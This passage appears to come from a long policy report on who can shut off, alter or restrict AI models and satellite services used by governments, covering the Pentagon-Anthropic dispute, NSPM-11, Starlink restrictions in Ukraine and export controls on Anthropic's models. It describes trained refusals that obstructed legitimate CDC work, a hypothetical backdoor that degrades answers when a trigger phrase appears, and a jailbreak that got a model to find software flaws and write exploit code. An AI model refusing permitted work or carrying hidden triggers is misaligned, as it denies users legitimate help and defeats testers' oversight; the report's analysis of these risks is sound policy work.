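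The government gains the most control when the model runs on government systems with no connection to outside networks, because nobody outside can send those machines a command. The developer could still restrict the copy before handing it over, for example with software that stops when a licence expires or encryption that only approved chips can unlock. Without such restrictions, the copy runs for as long as the government maintains the hardware.

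The table shows what each party can typically do in practice, although a contract may forbid some of it.

| Power | Hosted by the developer | Cloud company's government region | Isolated government systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut it off | Developer | Cloud company; developer only if it keeps access | Government, or the contractor running the system |
| Alter it | Developer | Whoever runs the servers and filters; a new version must come from the developer | Government can change filters; a new version must come from the developer |
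| See its use | Developer, subject to its privacy promises | Cloud company and customer, depending on who holds the logs | Government and its contractor |
| Copy the weights | Developer | Developer, and the cloud company unless encryption prevents it | Government, unless encryption prevents it |
| Retrain it | Developer | Developer; the customer too, if the cloud company offers retraining as a service | Government, if it can read the weights and has the chips, data and staff |

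Real arrangements mix these forms. Claude reached the classified networks through Palantir's software and Amazon's cloud, so three companies helped supply it. Even if one of them had no off switch, either of the others might have had one.

### The fear of a hidden switch

In his memo of 2 March, Emil Michael set out the government's fear that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude, or change its behaviour, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also worried about "drift", meaning that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

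The worry arose partly because an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit copies of media reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

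The evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was that Anthropic could not stop or change a model after delivery. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs the company's public sector business, said in a declaration that its only role in deployment was to provide the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Once the model was in service, Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" it. A deployed copy of Claude was also static, so it could not drift, and any change meant installing a new model in its place.

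Ramasamy works for Anthropic and had a reason to play down its powers. But the Pentagon and its contractors ran the systems and could have produced a record of any remote connection. The government offered no evidence against his account and relied on his description of the Pentagon's testing. Michael had ordered an audit of the Anthropic technology already in use, and the government did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

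The finding applies to Claude as installed on the Pentagon's systems. The commercial version has safeguards that check for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores but cannot block anything.

The government then relied instead on its fear that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version, and the D.C. Circuit accepted a similar argument. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the company "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security work. Anthropic's lack of remote access after delivery does not address this fear, because the change would be made before delivery.

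### Refusals that come with the model

A restriction that the developer has trained into a model goes wherever the weights go, unlike a usage policy, which is only a written rule. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, available from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic has disabled Claude from performing certain tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and also trains it on a "constitution", a document of general principles. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said these principles include "respecting values such as individual privacy and political freedom".

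The general principles a model is trained to follow could affect work that the contract permits. Suppose Anthropic had given in and deleted its ban on mass surveillance of Americans. Its lawyers could have done that quickly, but the weights would have stayed the same, and a model trained to respect privacy might still have declined an analyst's request that the "all lawful uses" clause allowed.

The same gap affects Michael's complaint that commanders would have to phone Anthropic for an exception to one of its two limits. Anthropic could waive a contract term over the phone, but if Claude itself refused the task, the waiver would not help the commander until somebody retrained or replaced the model. Anthropic could not make that change during the call if the model ran on a network the company had no access to.

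The best-documented refusals are those the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) encountered in 2025, before Anthropic and its partners adjusted the system. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, but it is also reasonable to make a model for the general public cautious about them. Judge Rita Lin found no sign that anyone at the CDC thought the restrictions were malicious or careless, or was unhappy with the solution.

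Both sides could cite the CDC case, since the developer's choices unintentionally obstructed legitimate work, but the developer also helped promptly. The problem would be harder to fix on an isolated system. If a filter was blocking the prompts, whoever ran the filter could loosen it, but if the refusals came from the model's weights, the agency would need a new version of the model or the means to retrain its own.

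It is much less clear how often Claude Gov refuses legitimate military requests. The D.C. Circuit relied on past refusals of government tasks, but the CDC was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic said that, apart from the dispute over usage limits, government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. The court was right that refusals trained into a model can persist after a contract changes, but the evidence that they had hampered the armed forces was weak.

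### What testing can find

The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new version of Claude before the Pentagon installs it. Testers give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests and only responds to feedback and requests.

Tests like these are good at finding common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If a model wrongly refuses one request in 20, a few hundred prompts will almost certainly reveal it. If a model fails at random on one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts will miss the fault about 90% of the time, and testers would need about 30,000 prompts to reduce that to 5%. Yet if each of the 1.3 million people the Pentagon counted on its general AI portal sent one request a day, the fault would appear about 130 times daily.

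A deliberate fault could be even harder to find, because a developer could in principle train a model to behave normally until its input contained a certain phrase, or the name of a certain country, and then give subtly worse answers. Ordinary tests would not reveal the fault unless one of them happened to include the trigger. Testers also cannot read the model's weights as they might read a program's source code, because nobody can yet fully explain what the weights do.

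These limits give some support to the government's fear of secret changes, but they apply to every supplier. Lin pointed out that many companies selling technology to the military could secretly add an unwanted function. The government offered no evidence that its existing tests would miss a flaw introduced by Anthropic. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT or Grok swaps one opaque model for another, so it makes the Pentagon safer only if the Pentagon has better reason to trust the new supplier.

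### How fast a frozen copy ages

The Pentagon conceded before Judge Lin that it decides when a new version goes into service, so it could avoid any change it distrusts by keeping the copy it has already tested. The D.C. Circuit rejected this option, writing that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". How far an old copy falls behind depends on how quickly newer models improve.

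METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If that length doubles every *d* months for the best models, it will be 2^(*t*/*d*) times as long after *t* months. A copy frozen at the start will still manage only the original length, which is 2^(−*t*/*d*) of what the best models can manage by then.

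METR estimated in March 2025 that the length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted signs of a faster pace in 2024. The table uses a doubling time of seven months and, to show the effect of faster progress, an assumed four months.

| Age of the copy | Share of the frontier if *d* = 7 | Share of the frontier if *d* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 59% |
| 6 months | 55% | 35% |
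| 12 months | 30% | 13% |
| 24 months | 9% | 2% |

If the best current model could complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, a year-old copy would manage tasks of about five hours at the slower pace and two hours at the faster one. A model's age counts from when it was at the frontier, not from when the government installs it, so the more carefully the Pentagon tests a model, the older it is when it enters service. After three months of security testing, a model could complete tasks only 74% as long as the best current model's on its first day at the slower pace, or 59% as long at the faster one.

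The percentages compare the length of tasks that models can complete, so a copy with 30% of the frontier's task length does not do 30% of the frontier's work. The copy can still do everything it could do on the day it arrived, which may be enough for years of translating intercepted messages or sorting documents. Engineers can also give an old model better tools and newer documents to search. METR's tasks are tidier than most military work, success half the time is a low standard for a weapon, and estimates for very long tasks are uncertain because few such tests exist. The doubling of task length might also speed up or stop.

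Freezing a model does the most harm when adversaries can use newer ones. A team defending a network with last year's model may face attackers using this year's, which makes the defenders' model less effective even though it hasn't changed. "Trapped in amber" is therefore a fair description of the problem for cyber operations but an exaggeration for routine translation.

A developer can stop the service at once if it hosts the model itself. If it has handed over the weights, it must rely on withholding the next version, which would not affect an operation that lasts a week but could leave the customer well behind after a year.

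### What NSPM-11 demands

On 5 June 2026, about three months after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, President Trump responded to the risk that a supplier could switch off a system. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security. In it, the White House complains of "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and promises a supply chain that "cannot be severed in times of conflict".

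Section 2(c) tells national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary is able to disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or prevent its use. The agencies must also ensure that none is able to materially modify the system without the government's knowledge and approval.

The wording does not make entirely clear whether approval excuses everything on the list or only modifications. On the stricter reading, a supplier is barred from having an off switch even with the government's consent. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet on the memorandum, supports the looser reading, under which nobody may disable, degrade or modify a system "without prior approval". Agencies will probably prefer the looser reading, because a company that runs its own servers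 can always turn them off.

Even the looser version is demanding, because it concerns what a supplier can do and not just what it has promised. A cloud company that promises never to suspend a service, as Google and Amazon reportedly promised Israel, can still suspend it. The supplier loses that ability completely only if the model runs on machines the supplier doesn't control.

Claude already met much of this standard, since Anthropic could not reach the copies on the Pentagon's systems. OpenAI, which replaced Anthropic after the Pentagon excluded it, claims more control over its delivered model. It says that it controls the safety filters, so its arrangement fits the standard less well. A stricter filter could degrade a military system by blocking requests that were previously allowed. To comply with section 2(c), OpenAI would at least have to get approval before making such a change.

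The memorandum's aims also conflict. It calls for "steerable" models, defining steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. For a large model, that usually means more training, so either the supplier must be able to modify the model, with approval, or the government must be able to do so itself. If an agency blocks the supplier from modifying the model and acquires no means of retraining it, neither can steer it very far.

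Under Section 3(b), agencies must terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, but must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets the memorandum as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The White House may well have intended this after its dispute with Anthropic, but the text is less clear. Section 2 does not contain the phrase "any lawful use". A company that can neither monitor compliance with its usage policy nor enforce it by technical means has very little ability to prevent uses that the policy prohibits.

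The penalty is also odd because the government fears losing a model in wartime, yet it would respond to a supplier that might withdraw one by giving the model up. That could deter a company that needs the revenue or worries about its other customers, but a company that already wants to leave would lose nothing. The one-year exceptions suggest the drafters knew some suppliers would be too useful to drop.

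### What contract terms could deliver

Custody is the term that comes closest to meeting section 2(c). If the government holds the weights on machines it administers, the supplier has no server to switch off. Government engineers can also take a digital fingerprint of the files to check that the model in use is exactly the one they tested, which is much harder when someone else runs it. But the government must then provide the chips and staff. NSPM-11 calls for a plan for high-security computing facilities, which large-scale custody would require.

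Developers have reasons to resist giving a government a copy of a model's weights. The weights are their most valuable asset, and a thief or a foreign intelligence service might steal any extra copy. Encryption reduces that risk, but if it lets the government run the model without reading the weights, the government can't retrain the model.

Software buyers have long used escrow as a compromise. The supplier deposits a copy with a neutral third party, which releases it to the buyer if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt or stops the service without permission. For a frontier model, the contract would have to require a new deposit with every version, because a deposited copy becomes outdated. The government would also need computers ready to run the model, or it might spend weeks installing it during the emergency that led to its release. And the parties could disagree about whether the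 conditions for release had been met.

Contract terms that require notice of changes suit hosted models better. A contract could require the supplier to announce each change weeks ahead, keep the old version running in the meantime and wait for the agency's approval. This would protect the agency from accidental disruption, which may be a more common problem than sabotage, but it would do little against a supplier that deliberately broke the contract. The agency could run the same tests every day to check that the model had not changed, but it would learn of a shutdown only when the model stopped responding.

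Retraining rights would let the government remove unwanted refusals without asking the developer. Adjusting a finished model takes far less computing than training one from the start, so a well-funded agency could do it. The agency would still need skilled staff, and it would have to retest the model after each adjustment because the change can damage other abilities. Rights in military AI have been hard to negotiate. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes problems that hampered the Pentagon's earlier purchase of Project Maven, and calls the Pentagon's approach to acquiring rights "a conflicted strategy pursued by threats and punitive measures".

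None of these terms would give the government the next model. A contract can promise each new version for five years, but if the developer refuses to deliver, a court may take months to decide, while the agency's copy becomes outdated, and may award only money. A contract also cannot ensure that the developer trains the next version well or that its best researchers stay. A government that retrains its own copy can change what the model refuses, but it would need a frontier developer's resources to keep up with newer models.

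*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* treats the memorandum as an attempt to manage this dependence. In it, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, writes that the United States relies on a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". He sees contracts, testing and a wider choice of suppliers as ways to gain bargaining power over companies the government cannot outbuild. This aim is more modest than the one in section 2(c), and more achievable. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also in that piece, asks how the country benefits from depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies.

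### What agencies have put in place

Section 2(c) has no deadline and no standard clause. Other parts of the memorandum were to supply the detail. Agencies had until 3 September to produce a policy for governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex, a plan for computing resources and a new version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. New purchasing procedures and standard testing methods were due by 3 October. The testing methods matter most for section 2(c) because they were to include ways to verify that a high-security system conforms to its specification.

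Outsiders have little way to tell whether this has changed any supplier's powers, because the annex is secret and agencies need to publish the testing methods only "where appropriate". The Pentagon announced its agreements with OpenAI, Google and its other classified suppliers before the memorandum, so agencies would have to amend those contracts or add terms to later orders for section 2(c) to apply. It is unclear whether they have.

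The Pentagon has made more visible progress in adding suppliers, which may help it more in practice than a contract clause would. But each remaining company can still shut down any model it hosts itself.

Nguyen wants Congress to write the memorandum's main safeguards into law, partly so that the executive does not set the limits of surveillance alone. Congress would first need to know what the contracts contain. According to Crowell & Moring, Trump ordered federal contractors on 20 November to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, and to withhold any communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged.

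## How satellite operators have withheld service in war

Satellite operators can cut off a customer's service, as Emil Michael feared Anthropic could, because the customer's equipment is useless without the satellites. The clearest case is Starlink, the internet network that Elon Musk's company SpaceX runs. Ukraine's army has depended on it since 2022, and Musk, Ukraine and apparently the White House have each wanted to restrict it since then.

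### Crimea and Kherson in 2022

Starlink users connect through a terminal, which is a portable dish. SpaceX can block a single terminal or cut off coverage of a whole area. The company began serving Ukraine in February 2022 at the country's request, as Savage (2023) reported for the defence publisher Janes. It donated 20,000 terminals, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Buying Musk’s Starlink for Ukraine* (2023), and foreign governments supplied more. By September 2022 SpaceX was saying it could not keep funding the service and wanted the Pentagon to pay, according to *Pentagon confirms it's buying SpaceX Starlink services for Ukraine*.

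Musk refused a Ukrainian request to enable Starlink near Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet, according to the corrected account by his biographer, Walter Isaacson. The Ukrainians had asked after discovering that they had no coverage there. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", Fortune (2023) reported. Isaacson had originally written in 2023 that Musk secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea to stop the attack. That is the best-known story about Musk cutting off service, but Isaacson corrected it within days, after Musk replied that SpaceX had never activated Starlink there (TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*).

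Accounts still differ on whether Musk switched off the coverage or never activated it. The Washington Post, which had published an extract from the book, said in a correction quoted by The Daily Wire that he had "already disabled" it before the attack. Euromaidan Press' *UP* reports that witnesses told Ukrainska Pravda he switched it off during the attack. All the accounts agree that Musk did not want Ukraine to use Starlink for this attack and that Ukraine could not overrule him.

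If the corrected version is right, Musk's refusal was more like Anthropic's two limits than like a wartime shutdown, because the limit on coverage was in place before the attack. But Anthropic had written its limits into a policy that the Pentagon could read, whereas the Ukrainians thought their coverage reached Crimea.

In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown of Starlink service during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. The Daily Asian Age reprinted the story as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). Three people familiar with the order said Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Ukrainian troops lost communications and drone surveillance, and artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser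 to the armed forces said troops therefore failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav, although Ukraine later retook the town.

SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify any errors. Musk had written four months earlier, "We would never do such a thing." Reuters could not establish what prompted the order, exactly when Musk gave it or how long the outage lasted. Its sources believed he was worried that Ukrainian advances would provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons.

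The outage seems well established, since people near the front experienced it and five others described Ukrainian officials' panicked calls to the Pentagon. The evidence that Musk ordered it is good but comes from three anonymous people. The claim that it caused the encirclement at Beryslav to fail is the weakest, because encirclements can fail for many reasons.

If Reuters is right, Kherson is a much better precedent than Crimea for what Michael feared, because SpaceX withdrew a working service from an army during an operation. The soldiers did not know whether the cause was a technical fault, sabotage or something else, so they could not have known whom to ask to restore the service.

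### What the Pentagon's contract changed

In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never meant Ukraine to use Starlink "for offensive purposes" and had taken steps to prevent it. In June the Pentagon confirmed it was buying the service for Ukraine but would not disclose the contract's price, timing or length (Defense News (2023)). It is not publicly known whether SpaceX gave up its right to restrict military uses.

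After Isaacson's book came out that September, senators asked why Musk, rather than a government official, had been making such decisions. Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, said no private citizen "can have the last word" on US national security, Fortune (2023) reported. Hegseth made much the same complaint about Anthropic in 2026.

The Pentagon later paid to move some of Ukraine's terminals to Starshield, SpaceX's encrypted service for governments, which runs on the Starlink satellites. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine’s Access to Starshield* (2024) put the number at 3,000 in December 2024. Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals by April 2025, so only about 6% were on Starshield.

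The contracts made the Pentagon SpaceX's customer, while Ukraine remained only a user. This gave the US government a stronger claim on the service than Ukraine had, though not a completely secure one. In 2025, during a quarrel with President Trump, Musk threatened to decommission a spacecraft the United States relies on to carry astronauts. He withdrew the threat, but NASA's lawyers had already felt obliged to consider whether it counted as notice of termination, two people told Reuters. The US government had about $22 billion in contracts with SpaceX at the time.

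### Blocking Russian users

Russian forces were using Starlink too, on terminals smuggled in from abroad. *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) reports that they had used it for communications since at least the end of 2023 and began guiding drones with it on a large scale in December 2025. On 26 January 2026 one such drone circled over Kyiv for several hours.

SpaceX could not cut off all service at the front because Ukrainian troops there needed the same network, The Washington Times (2026) noted. In the summer of 2024, SpaceX had disabled hundreds of unauthorised terminals after discussions with the Pentagon, but UNITED24 Media reports that this did not solve the problem.

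The first new measure, in place by 31 January, blocked signals to terminals moving faster than 90 km/h, according to The Insider. The measure targeted drones. Two days later Ukraine announced a whitelist, which its government compiles and SpaceX enforces. A terminal in Ukraine now works only if its identifiers are on the list. Soldiers register their terminals through the army's battlefield management system and civilians through post offices and service centres. Within days Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Russian terminals "have already been blocked" (The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions*).

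The cut-off hurt the Russian army. A NATO official told reporters that it had put the Russians in "somewhat of a command and control predicament" and that any replacement would probably be less effective (The Moscow Times, 2026). Ukraine then made its largest gains on its own territory in more than two years, according to Semafor, although the timing alone doesn't show how much the cut-off contributed. Kolomychenko (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argued that Russia could find substitutes.

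Khimich reports that a Russian agent registered more than 1,000 terminals on the whitelist. SpaceX could block any terminal it was told to, but it relied on Ukraine to know who was using each one.

### The speed cap of October 2026

Eight months later somebody used a similar speed limit against Ukraine. Overnight on 13–14 October, Starshield terminals stopped working on fast-moving objects, including drones. The next day they worked in motion again, but only up to 160 km/h. That is too slow for drones that intercept fast Russian attack drones. Soldiers in a trench or a truck might not have noticed the cap, and some Ukrainian media reported that service was back to normal.

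Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that Pentagon leaders had received a message from inside the White House that Ukraine's Starshield service needed to be slowed (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, The Straits Times, 2026). At the time, Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries because he blamed the attacks for high energy prices before the midterm elections.

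A senior official said the president had never made such a request. The White House did not say whether anyone else had, and called the disruption a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). Musk said the US government owns and controls the Starshield systems, so any limits are up to the military or the president.

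A malfunction is unlikely, since 160 km/h is almost exactly 100 miles per hour and faults don't usually produce round numbers. Who gave the order is less certain, though a senior Ukrainian official also said that Kyiv had been told it was a White House decision. On 23 October Trump said that Musk had lifted the limits, according to h.ua's *Генеральний інспектор Пентагону відмовився розслідувати перебої Starlink і Starshield в Україні* (2026), and the next day President Zelensky confirmed that speeds were back to normal. Trump's remark seems to conflict with Musk's claim that the limits were not up to him, but they could both be right if the government made the decision and SpaceX's engineers carried it out.

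The 161 km/h cap on Ukraine's Starshield links was back by 12 November (Zoria, *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*, 2026), and nobody in Washington had yet said who ordered the first one. Four Republican and five Democratic senators had asked the Pentagon's inspector general to find out. His office declined, telling them that it was a contractual matter (ABC News, *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine*, 2026) and that the Air Force and Space Force were better placed to answer (Meduza, *Pentagon watchdog declines to investigate Starlink outages in Ukraine*, 2026). Two Democrats, Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons, then gave Elon Musk until 30 November to confirm that SpaceX had kept its records (YAC News, *Senate Democrats demand Elon Musk preserve SpaceX records*, 2026).

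Senators wanted an official instead of Musk to make these decisions in 2023, and in 2026 an official apparently did, but the senators could not find out which one. The Pentagon's contracts seem to have moved the power to restrict part of Ukraine's service from a company to a foreign government. Zelensky said in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says* that Ukraine has also had to ask Washington for permission to use Starlink over Russian territory.

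### Satellite images

The US government can withhold satellite images in several ways, and the simplest is to stop sharing images it has bought. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency buys images from commercial satellite operators and lets some allies view them through an online portal. In March 2025, after Trump paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, the agency suspended Ukraine's access (Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025)). Arab News reported that Maxar, one of the suppliers, disabled the Ukrainian accounts and said the government had made the decision.

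Several industry sources said the US government had not stopped their companies from photographing Ukraine. The suspension therefore cut off only the imagery that Washington was paying for. Access began to return on 12 March, a day after talks between the United States and Ukraine ended the pause, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine*.

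The government also has power over images it hasn't bought, because American companies need a licence to operate imaging satellites. Under the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), it could use "shutter control" to limit what a company photographed or to restrict certain images to government-approved recipients. The Commerce Department replaced those rules in 2020, hoping to keep the United States the "flag of choice" for satellite operators (Federal Register (2020)). Officials can still order temporary limits on some satellites, but a government that uses this power too freely may drive companies to countries outside its control.

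In October 2001, as the United States began bombing Afghanistan, the Pentagon had shutter control, the power to restrict imaging, over Ikonos, then the only commercial satellite selling pictures detailed enough to show objects about a metre across. Instead of using this power, it bought exclusive rights to every image Ikonos took of Afghanistan, under a contract renewable each month. The first month cost more than $1 million according to UPI (2001), while The Nation's *Their Spy in the Sky* put the price at $2 million a month or more. Patterson (2001) noted that the rights never expired, so the company could not sell the pictures even after the war.

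The US government avoided a court case by paying Space Imaging, the struggling company that owned Ikonos, instead of invoking shutter control. An association of broadcast news directors had promised to challenge shutter control as unconstitutional censorship the first time the government used it, according to Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism*. Space Imaging had little reason to object to the deal, which its spokesman called "a sound business transaction" (RCFP). France instead forbade its own company, Spot Image, to sell pictures of Afghanistan, FlightGlobal reported.

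During the war with Iran in 2026, the US government seems to have got a similar result just by asking. Planet Labs, a Californian company, first delayed its images of the region by 96 hours and then by 14 days, according to The American Bazaar (2026). On 4 April it told customers that it would withhold all those taken since 9 March, probably until the war ended. The government had asked all providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold", according to Planet's email, which The Free Press Journal quoted.

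Vantor (formerly Maxar) also restricted access, but said that it was following its own rules and that the government had not contacted it (New Space Economy, *Satellite Imagery Blackout*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with Planet's email. In any case, a company that needs a government licence, and often government contracts, has good reason to agree to a voluntary request.

### What carries over to AI models

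A company that hosts an AI model can cut off a customer at least as fast as SpaceX can, and it can likewise choose which users to block. Blocking by user has the same weakness as Ukraine's whitelist, because a blocked person can open an account under a false name and use the model.

Restricting access by location is less reliable for AI than for Starlink. SpaceX needs to know roughly where a terminal is to send it a signal, but someone in a country where an AI model is blocked can relay requests through a computer in a country where it is allowed.

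A host could easily copy the speed cap by limiting how many requests a customer can send each minute. An officer typing questions would hardly notice, but a system that sorts thousands of intercepted messages might become useless. The customer might mistake the limit for a fault, or recognize it but not know whether the developer, the cloud company or a government had imposed it. An ally using an American model through a Pentagon contract would be in much the same position as Ukraine with Starshield, because both the supplier and the government paying for the service could restrict it.

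A government would find it much harder to buy exclusive rights to an AI model. Ikonos passed over Afghanistan only briefly, and the Pentagon could buy all of that time for a few million dollars a month. An AI developer can sell the same model to millions of customers at once, and would want compensation for losing them. At the rate Anthropic gave in February, its revenue was more than $1.1 billion a month.

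The Starlink precedent mostly doesn't apply to a model in government custody, which can keep running without the developer. Such a model is more like satellite images that a customer has already downloaded. Ukraine could still view its old images after the suspension in March 2025, but images of a moving army can be out of date within hours. A model stays useful for much longer, so a government with custody could get through a cut-off as short as that one without much difficulty.

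## Export controls and the power to stop a release

Unlike American operators of imaging satellites, AI developers do not need a government licence to offer their products. But on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic withdrew both from all customers worldwide that night.

### Items, people and single companies

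The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department decide which exports need a licence. Its Bureau of Industry and Security administers the rules, which cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Whether an exporter needs a licence usually depends on the item, its destination, who will use it and for what. Advanced AI chips have been on the control list for years. The Biden administration added model weights in January 2025, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would rescind that rule, which it has not enforced. In early June 2026 a developer therefore needed no licence to offer a new model to foreign customers.

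An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to an engineer who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, this counts as an export to India. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains how these "deemed exports" work. Releases to US citizens and permanent residents are not deemed exports, because they do not count as foreign persons.

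To control a new item, the department would normally publish a rule and invite comments. It can instead send an is-informed letter, which notifies one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for named exports, and which takes effect at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, and has often followed them with a public rule. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, covering every foreign person in the world.

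### Four days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had filters that blocked most hacking-related requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, who could use it to find and fix software flaws.

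The US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

Trust between the two sides was already poor, partly because of the Pentagon dispute and partly because of a quarrel over the earlier Mythos model. Drawing partly on The Washington Post, Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. By the time Fable came out, the National Security Agency was pressing for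 emergency export controls.

Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models and had invested at least $13 billion in the company, raised the alarm. Its researchers had found a way around Fable's filters (a "jailbreak") that got the model to identify weaknesses in software. Amazon told Anthropic first, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy also said he was worried about every developer's frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies, which it does not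 name, also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a "national security threat" that they did not describe. Anthropic refused. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before making either model available to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. He warned of civil and criminal penalties.

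The letter left Americans free to use the models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it took both models offline for everyone by about 10 p.m.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fable had written code to exploit one of the weaknesses Amazon's researchers found. Anthropic later gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could do it. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had only asked what ordinary defenders would ask.

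Anthropic was defending its own product and had shown Moussouris the report. Even so, she and the company gave specific evidence that others could check, while officials did little more in public than describe the threat. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone who wanted this particular help that Friday night could have got it from another model. The government's better argument was about the company's attitude. A source familiar with officials' thinking told Axios that they would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it.

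### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible for any current model. More than 120 security and technology professionals had already asked Lutnick to lift the order in an open letter dated 14 June (PYMNTS, *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*). On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent him twelve questions, including whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard and who would decide when to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

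Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an approved list and to their foreign employees. He also let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. Fable 5 stayed blocked. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but returned first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

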